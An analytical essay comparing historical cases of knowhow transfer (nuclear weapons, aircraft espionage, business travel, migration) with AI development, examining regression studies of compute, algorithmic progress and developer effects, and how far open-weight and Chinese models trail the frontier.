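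Hymans mainly blames bad management. In Iraq, the official in charge asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head privately thought it would take two years, said one year because he was afraid, and was told to do it in 45 days. An expensive rotor then cracked on its first test run. Libya bought everything the Pakistani dealer A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in packing crates.

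MacKenzie and Spinardi see Iraq as a case of missing knowhow, because it bought advanced equipment but lacked people who could use it. Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap, since a frightened team learns poorly and doesn't use what it knows. The difference matters because, if Hymans is right, a rich newcomer can hire capable people and still fail, and we can learn little from its failure about how hard the knowledge is to acquire.

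The strongest evidence against the knowhow explanation is that the Soviet Union, France and China all built atomic bombs without much personal contact with an earlier design team. Given enough time and money, skilled scientists could re-create what they had not been taught. They also had a large advantage over the Americans of 1942 because they knew a bomb was possible.

Programmes that developed "without contact" could still draw on foreign training. Carrigan (*Learning to build the bomb*, 2007) finds that successful nuclear states sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian energy programmes, and then brought them home. They almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This fits the principle of relatedness quite well, because much of what people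 learn from running a reactor is also useful for making a bomb.

Carrigan's example from Iran resembles the TEA laser. Many Iranian centrifuges were flying apart, and the engineers took some time to discover that technicians had assembled them with bare hands. The sweat left on the parts was enough to unbalance a machine spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The mistake destroyed a number of centrifuges and probably wasted weeks of work, but technicians could prevent it by wearing gloves.

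Design may need less knowhow than construction. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They produced a design, but they did not have to cast plutonium or build anything. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also concede that a group willing to take shortcuts might make a crude bomb fairly quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Matching an advanced arsenal, however, seems to require long experience.

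### Stolen aircraft designs

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that starting late is much less of an advantage in developing weapons than it used to be. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers benefit because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it. The paper compares Germany's naval competition with Britain between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*. When the paper was written, China was still struggling to match American jets despite industrial espionage.

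Their explanation is that weapons have become far more complex. In War on the Rocks, they point out that a very small imperfection can make a modern aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. Removing such faults takes years of testing. A thief can see the finished part in a stolen drawing, but may not learn from it which features matter or what went wrong with earlier versions.

This account is reasonable, but the two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity. Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China was catching up across much of its industry and faced Western restrictions on arms sales. Espionage also rarely obtains everything. If spies failed to get written test records and manufacturing instructions, secrecy would explain part of the gap that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity.

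### Business travellers and migrants

Case studies like these leave open whether contact matters in ordinary industries. In *Knowledge Diffusion in the Network of International Business Travel* (2020), Michele Coscia, Frank Neffke and Ricardo Hausmann used anonymised corporate card spending to map business travel between countries, then compared the map with data on each country's industries and exports. An industry tended to grow in countries that received more visitors from places specialising in it. Travel also helped predict which industries would appear or disappear, and was more strongly associated with these changes than trade, foreign investment or migration was.

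Coscia and colleagues interpret the effect as causal. The main objection is that companies may send people to places where they already expect to expand, in which case growth causes the visits. Card data also don't show whether a visitor was an engineer training a local team or a salesperson selling it a machine. Hausmann has said that permanently ending international business travel would cost a double-digit percentage of global GDP, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the ordinary differences between countries in the study's data.

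In *Migration, Knowledge Diffusion and the Comparative Advantage of Nations* (2018), Dany Bahar and Hillel Rapoport studied migrants who stay. For an average country, having 10% more immigrants from countries that export a product was associated with a 2% higher likelihood of starting to export it within the next decade. This increase is relative, so a 5% chance would rise to 5.1%. The effect is small for any one product, though it could add up over hundreds of them.

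Here too the cause is hard to establish. Migrants may choose countries whose industries are already growing, and they bring business contacts as well as skills. A migrant who knows buyers could help a country start exporting something its factories could already make. Together, the two studies make it likely that people carry something economically valuable across borders, but they do not separate the effect of knowhow from other effects.

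Complex products do spread eventually. Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025), in *Optimizing Economic Complexity*, report that assembled cars fell from 17th to 208th in a complexity ranking of 817 products between 1962 and 2016. They fell because middle- and lower-income countries such as Thailand, Turkey and Morocco had become specialised exporters of cars, not because cars had become simpler.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

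AI developers can copy much more exactly than the builders of lasers or bombs could. Two weapons made from the same drawings differ because materials and workers differ, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote weapons specialists who say that documentation has never been exact enough to guarantee replication. A copy of a training program is identical to the original, so a correction such as Hugging Face's one-line fix for SmolLM3's random seeds works for anyone using the same software. The laboratory that struggled with its laser electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it never heard about the banister rail.

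Much of what the older studies call tacit consists of small facts that somebody had to discover by trial and error. Software is a very good way to pass on such facts, because a user can benefit from a correction without knowing there was a problem. But this helps only with what developers release, and the leading ones have good reasons to keep their corrections private.

AI developers also get faster feedback than nuclear bomb designers did. A small training run can give a result in hours or days, and developers can watch the loss throughout a run and repeat a stretch that goes wrong, as the K2 Team did. Bomb designers could not do this with a test. The explosion destroyed the nearby instruments, and the designers mostly learned the combined result of everything that had happened inside. If knowhow comes from practice, people who can practise this often should acquire it much sooner.

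Small, inexpensive runs do not always give developers the practice they need, because some faults, such as Lablup's storage bottleneck, appear only at large scale. A developer that can afford only small runs resembles the weapons designers during the moratorium, who grew more confident in their programs without full-scale tests to correct them.

The number of large runs may therefore matter more than the number of years. If a team needed ten large runs to become really good, it would take two and a half years at one run every three months, or ten years at one run a year. Nobody knows how many runs a team actually needs, but free documents and programs would not shorten the wait for a team that can rarely afford a large run.

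Mistakes also have different consequences in AI development. A small fault can ruin a stealth aircraft, but SmolLM3 kept learning despite its faulty seeds. Imperfect knowhow usually produces a worse model rather than no model, which makes it easier to enter the field. But the team may not realise anything is wrong, whereas the failure of Livermore's first bomb was obvious because its tower was still standing.

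Another reason the long delays in the nuclear cases are a poor guide to AI is that those countries had to build an industry to make plutonium or enrich uranium, while most AI developers can buy their chips. A country that had to make its own advanced chips would face a task closer to that of the bomb builders.

Finally, governments tried to keep weapons designers away from other countries' programmes, whereas AI researchers can usually change employers. In this respect AI is more like the TEA laser, which spread between laboratories through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges. Even if knowhow is essential to building a frontier model, a well-equipped rival could acquire it within a year or two if it can hire or talk to people who have done the work.

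## Statistical studies of compute, shared methods and developer effects

Case histories can show that knowhow mattered to a technology, but not how much. For AI, researchers can try to estimate how much it mattered, because many developers have trained similar models and run the same tests on them. If two developers use equal compute in the same year and one ends up with a much better model, that developer either had something the other lacked or was lucky.

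The "secret sauce" study by Mertens and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure the effects of compute, shared methods and individual developers. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

### The regression and its terms

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

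ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + slope × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

On the left, y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, y / (1 − y). It is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. As compute grows, scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Log-odds are useful because they turn this curve into roughly a straight line.

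The constant sets the starting level. Training compute is estimated at six operations per weight per token, so a model with 1 billion weights and 1 trillion training tokens counts as 6 × 10²¹ operations. The slope is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

The period effect is an amount added for every model released in the same nine- to twelve-month period. It reflects improvements that developers shared, such as published methods. The developer effect is a fixed amount for each of ten major developers, measured against a group of small ones. The model effect is whatever remains.

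Dividing an effect by the slope and raising 10 to the result gives its compute factor. An effect of 0.5 gives 0.5 ÷ 0.79 = 0.63, and 10^0.63 is about 4.3. A developer without that advantage would need about 4.3 times the compute to get the same score.

By this conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. All of that progress came between the first and middle periods, so it wasn't steady. The developer effects are below, with compute factors calculated from the published coefficients where the study's text doesn't give them.

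| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's three leaders, are among the least certain. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI's factor runs from 0.2, which would make it less efficient than the small developers, to above 500. The clearest evidence of a secret sauce concerns Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which has a model in the current top ten.

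Models from the same developer also differ widely. Among the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of the model effects would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Some of this gap is deliberate, because developers make specialised models, and some probably comes from errors in the compute figures. But it also suggests that even an experienced team can't be sure how well a particular model will turn out.

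### Dividing up the credit

To measure how much each factor matters across all the models, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity alone explains 20%, and together they explain 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it enters the calculation first and 30 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 35. The developer's share is the average of 20 and 10, which is 15. The method splits the 10-point overlap equally, regardless of which factor caused it.

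Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% in a sample of 122 models from the ten major developers. The study gives the developers' share as 14–18% in one passage and 14–34% in another, and these ranges cover different samples. The whole regression explains 52.6% of the variation in the full sample and 63.7% among the major developers. Subtracting compute leaves developers and periods together with about 21 points in the full sample and 19 among the major developers. Periods account for at least 3 points in every sample, so the 18% must belong to the full sample and the 14% to the major developers.

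A share of 34% doesn't fit either sample. The study also splits the major developers' models by compute into two halves of 61 models each, and the figure must come from one of these. Models within each half have more similar compute, so compute can explain less of the difference between them. The developers' share can therefore rise even if their advantages are no larger.

### Performance at the frontier

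The claim that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance is based on another calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and added up the terms of the equation for each. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

These percentages depend on the score chosen as the starting point, because log-odds have no natural lowest value. The published figures fit a starting score of about 0.1%. Starting at 1% would change them to about 63% and 84%.

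The improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Given the slope, that accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

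The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other large proprietary models in the data are outside estimates. Excluding the models with these estimates, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributes 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. However, the study's other terms for this comparison don't add up to the remainder.

The result also assumes that the slope is the same at every model size, but it is only 0.47 among the major developers' larger models. At that slope, 5,000 times the compute would account for a gain of 1.7, and almost a third of the total gain would have to come from something else. Errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten a slope, so 0.47 may be too low. Compute is the largest contributor in every version, but its 80–90% share is less certain than it appears.

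Below the frontier, efficiency matters more. The least compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the study period, and developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold. Matching an old model now takes far less compute, even though the leaders needed enormous amounts to move ahead.

The study relies mainly on one benchmark. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute's share for the top model was lower, at 73–75%, and the gap between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The sample also ends in March 2025 and excludes ten reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When these models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

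### Why the developer effect doesn't measure knowhow

The developer effect that Mertens and colleagues estimate mixes trade secrets with knowhow. It also includes the benefit of distilling a stronger "teacher" model, which a company can copy onto a drive.

When a small model is trained on data from a larger "teacher" model, researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute and count only the small model's, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some of the large factors for Microsoft and Nvidia could therefore reflect uncounted compute. Epoch AI cites Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, as a good example of what synthetic data can do.

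The comparison group is also unusual. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. When someone fine-tunes a copy of Llama, the study includes all of Meta's training compute in the new model's total. Comparing Meta with small developers therefore partly means comparing it with people who adapted Meta's own models and so benefited from its knowhow.

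The value of knowhow could also be larger than the developer effect. Skills that spread to every developer raise the period effect instead. If one developer learns faster than the others, the fixed developer effect captures only its average advantage, and the rest ends up in the model effects. The compute term can also capture some knowhow.

### How compute can hide knowhow

Developers choose how much compute to use, and capable teams may use more of it. Suppose ten times the compute adds only 0.5 to the log-odds, but teams that use ten times as much tend to have skills that add another 0.29. A regression without data on those skills would give compute a slope of 0.79, which wrongly includes the effect of skill.

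Developer effects remove the part of this problem caused by differences between companies that stay constant over time. They don't help if a team becomes more skilled as it scales up, or if it saves its largest runs for the methods that did best in small tests.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the error can overstate or understate the effect of scale. A company with excellent data engineers may also have the largest dataset, in which case the effect of their skill is attributed to scale. But a company whose methods are much better than its rivals' may already be ahead and see no reason to scale up, which makes scale look less important than it is.

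He simulated both cases with algorithms that improved by 45% a year. When better methods went with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year. At a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much the developers' methods differ, which nobody knows.

Whitfill also compared an influential 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues with controlled experiments, in which the methods stay the same while the amount of data changes. The experiments gave an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of more data, but Ho's regression gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the regression underestimated the effect of scale and overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill treats this comparison as a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many ways. Still, it is a reason not to assume that statistical studies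 always attribute to compute gains that came from knowhow.

The lack of data on failed runs is probably a bigger problem for the knowhow question. A developer whose large training run fails has no model to submit to a leaderboard, so the large runs in the data are mostly successful ones. They can show how much compute helped teams that were able to use it, but not how much it would help another developer that bought the same chips.

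In the equation, a developer's efficiency also multiplies its compute by the same factor at every size. If large runs require skills that small ones don't, as Lablup's storage fault suggests, the best teams' advantage should grow with size. Testing this would require a separate slope for each developer, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to estimate one.

Better evidence would come from changes in compute that are unrelated to a team's skill. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or events that change one without changing the other. Frontier developers are unlikely to assign their chips at random, so most useful cases will have to come from outside events.

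### Where efficiency gains come from

If we know which methods improved efficiency, we can better judge whether a follower could have copied them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the methods of 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012 to get the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments meant to find the sources of this improvement.

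Researchers trained a small modern model, then replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total reduction of 21.7 times compared with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. When the changes were tested together, the reduction was only 7.9 times.

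The switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was different because its benefit grew with compute. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times.

Another 3.7-fold gain came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding that developers should increase the number of weights and the amount of training data in equal proportion. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

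Both are codified knowledge that anyone can read, but developers with the most compute benefited most. The 2026 model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is an extreme version of this. It sets model capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If A improves from 10 to 100, a developer with T = 100 goes from 1,000 to 10,000, but a developer with T = 10 stays at 100. The gap grows from 10-fold to 100-fold without either developer keeping secrets or having special skills.

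Compute can also help a developer learn which methods are worth using. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an idea may also look poor in small tests and become valuable later. A developer limited to small tests would not discover either kind of idea unless somebody else published the findings.

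The evidence for these very large gains is thin. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that methods may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at that scale. If compute had been scarce, they might have found different methods.

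Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reached a seemingly conflicting result. They trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while better recipes helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

Much of the conflict arises because the two groups tested different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figures leave out the move to Transformers, the change that matters most in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets. The two groups agree that individual gains don't simply multiply. In Patel and Han's study, the best data and best recipe together were worth about 15 times the 2019 versions, rather than the 44 times that multiplying their separate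 gains would give.

This 15-fold gain came entirely from public material, so a newcomer could have achieved it at small scale with little more than reading and downloading. Private data might have helped much more, but the experiment can't show that. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

They think better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips slows the work. A method that prevents a large run from failing may save no compute in a small one, so these experiments would miss its value. In a study of finished models, the method's benefit would appear as an effect of using more compute.

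### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers also disagree about the overall pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, but calls the method quite unreliable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of tasks that AI models can complete to estimate a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37.

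| Source | Basis of the estimate | Yearly reduction in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to larger runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress only, converted here to a yearly rate | About 3.5 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks that models complete | 3.5 times |
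| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Newer models that match older ones | 10 times (median) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several studies, including later training stages | 10 times |

The lower estimates leave out more. Patel and Han's small runs can't show gains that appear only at scale, and Mertens and colleagues' figure excludes improvements that developers kept private. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3.5 to 10 each year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match their present models in one to two years. This assumes that the improvements reach that developer and work equally well with less compute.

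### Developments since the sample ended

A finding that compute drove the frontier from 2022 to early 2025 may not hold for models released since March 2025. Epoch AI observed in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it considered better data the more likely explanation.

Developers' progress also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) compared how fast each company's best models were improving on an index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, possibly because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. The data are sparse, but a single fixed effect per developer would miss such a change.

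Pachocki (November 2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own record of pre-training loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. The record covers thirteen models from one company, tested on the same text, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing companies. But it doesn't cover everything that makes a finished model good, since pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

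A falling loss doesn't show whether compute or better methods caused it. Another pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a larger stock of compute at about the same time. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If gw is right, one of the world's best-funded developers had chips it couldn't use well until its researchers learned how, and a regression on the finished models would attribute much of the resulting improvement to compute.

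## Measurements of how far followers trail the frontier

Another way to look for knowhow is to measure how long a follower takes to reach a score the leaders have reached. If the scarce input takes years to acquire, this lag should be long.

### How to compute a lag

To calculate how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the frontier, Raschka looks for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index, a scale Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. A lag measured this way keeps growing until the follower releases a better model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

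The measured lag depends on which dates are used. *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* ("The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is gradually catching up with Claude Opus", Le Fil IA, 2026) reported the model's scores on 23 October, so Moonshot had already presented it by then. Counting to that day gives a lag of 52 days. A lag measured at release will also usually be shorter than an average over several months, because the follower is closest to the frontier when it has just released a model.

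A lag is less exact than a number of days suggests, because the leaders advance in steps. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months before, with 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months before. The usual rule therefore gives K2.6 a lag of five months, but if K2.6 had scored two points lower, the lag would have been more than eight months. K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

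Both scales rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. Adding a harder test therefore needn't make every model look worse. The method works only if enough models have taken both the old and new tests. A single number also can't show that a model is strong at coding and weak at something else.

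### What the measurements found

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points.

Analysts who compared 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 measured the lag on each test separately instead of using a common scale. They set thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each one to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024 and crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka's method gives R1 the same lag, 130 days.

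Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead fitted trends to task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model fails half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists lags it has measured in narrower areas.

| Source | Basis of the measurement | Date | Open-weight models' lag |
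|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Thresholds on public tests | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Thresholds on private tests | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla | Fit to METR's task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
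| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, several flagship models at release | 2024–2026 | About 2–6 months |

The measured lag differs most between public and private tests. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, or practise on tasks that closely resemble them. They can't do this as easily when the tester keeps the questions private, so the longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. But all three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so some of the difference may reflect the type of task. Private testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

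The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. The 17-benchmark comparison found that it was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI development as in the one before. It used different tests for each era and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the next era, that of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

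Their 8.5-month lag also starts with o1-preview, but on their tests the original R1 fell short of that model, and only an updated version, released in May 2025, caught up. The choice of tests therefore doubled the measured lag behind the same closed model. Raschka's lags at release don't show a steady trend either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

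### Chinese models and open-weight models

The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, though news reports often treat them as the same because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The gap between open and closed models depends partly on what companies choose to release. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, open-weight models would catch up immediately, without any other developer having learned how to build such a model.

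The two gaps also have different histories. Qi reports that, by Epoch AI's tracking, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by about seven months on average, and at times by about four. That average is longer than Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models, probably because it covers earlier years, when Meta's models were among the best open-weight ones. In the analysis of the 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open-weight models made the lag notably longer before July 2024 but barely changed it afterwards.

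The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on the Progress Index. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon has plenty of money and chips, so this is some evidence that compute alone doesn't determine who follows most closely. The evidence is weaker because we don't know how much compute Amazon used or whether it kept a better model for itself.

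Some comparisons of China and the United States measure a difference in scores instead of a delay. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. A month later, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. By December, Qi was asking why the United States had pulled ahead again.

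### Why the gap looked so large in December 2026

Qi cited the Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. In October Kimi had ranked fourth, three points behind the leader.

This is consistent with Raschka's three-month lag, because a follower three months behind can be far behind in performance if the leaders improved a lot in that time. It does not show that the gap widened by 15 points, because Artificial Analysis had changed the test.

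According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0, introduced in October, gave half its weight to new or replacement tests. The two largest, at 15% each, were FrontierCode 2.0 and a set of scientific tasks that the model carries out on a computer. In FrontierCode 2.0, a code change scores zero if it fails any essential check. Harder physics problems and a new set of difficult academic questions received 10% each.

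The share of private tests also rose, from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2, when Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it wanted to prevent developers from gaming the index. In version 5.0, tests with private questions or answers make up about 60% of the total weight.

An earlier revision doubled the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, Kimi scored 57 and Claude scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). On version 4.3, in September, the same models scored 44 and 50. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to the older public tests, or the older tests may have been too easy to separate the two models. The total scores don't show which explanation is right.

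| 2026 | Index version | Leading open-weight model | Leading closed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.0 | 54 (Kimi K2.6) | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 6 |
| June | 4.1 | 44 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 16 |
| July | 4.1 | 57 (Kimi K3) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | 44 (Kimi K3) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 9 |
| October | 4.3.2 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights not yet public) | 58 | 3 |
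| December | 5.0.2 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 18 |

In June the difference was almost as large as in December, but a single release from Moonshot cut it to three points within a month. The index version did not change during that time, so this was a real improvement on those tests. One large gap measured soon after the leaders release new models is therefore poor evidence of a trend.

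We can roughly separate the effects of the new test and the new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 47, and the whole drop came from the test because the model was the same. If the score of October's leader also fell by 8 points, from 58 to 50, the test didn't change the gap between them, and newer closed models account for all of the gap's 15-point increase. If the leader's score didn't fall at all, the test added 8 points to the gap and newer closed models added the other 7, which is still almost half the increase.

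Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Measuring a trend with version 5.0 would require running it on the older models too. The Progress Index is a better guide because it puts old and new models on one scale. On that index, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by December it was back to about 95 days. The evidence so far doesn't show that Chinese developers are taking longer to catch up, though they may well be further behind in ability than they were in October.

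### Does catching up take years?

On general tests, the best followers have repeatedly matched a leader's score within about two to ten months, including after the leaders introduced a new kind of training. The simplest version of the knowhow explanation, in which even well-equipped followers need years to match the frontier, is therefore wrong.

Reasoning models are a good case to study because followers had little experience of training them when o1-preview came out. DeepSeek took between 4.3 and 8.5 months to match it, depending on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major laboratory was publishing related research by mid-2024, so DeepSeek did not start from nothing. It still had to turn those ideas into a working model, but doing so did not take years.

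But a lag does not measure how long a follower spent learning. A developer could train models for five years before getting within three months of the leaders, and its lag would still be three months. Short lags therefore don't refute the theory's prediction, which is about beginners.

Moonshot's record looks like that of a follower gaining experience. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, matched a level on Epoch AI's index that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed ten months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was five months behind. Raschka puts the next two models about three months and two months behind. These figures come from more than one scale, and the first is somewhat unfair to Moonshot because Kimi K2 was not a reasoning model. Even so, Moonshot seems to have closed most of its gap in about sixteen months. More practice, more compute or more published methods could explain this.

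Defenders of the knowhow explanation can also argue that the published lags are too short, because leaders may have unreleased models that reached the same scores earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of at most 114 days for Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 had also waited 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days to 178, or about six months. With GPT-4's delay, it would be 282 days, or about nine months. These are upper estimates, because Moonshot must also have finished training its model some time before release, and that delay should be subtracted.

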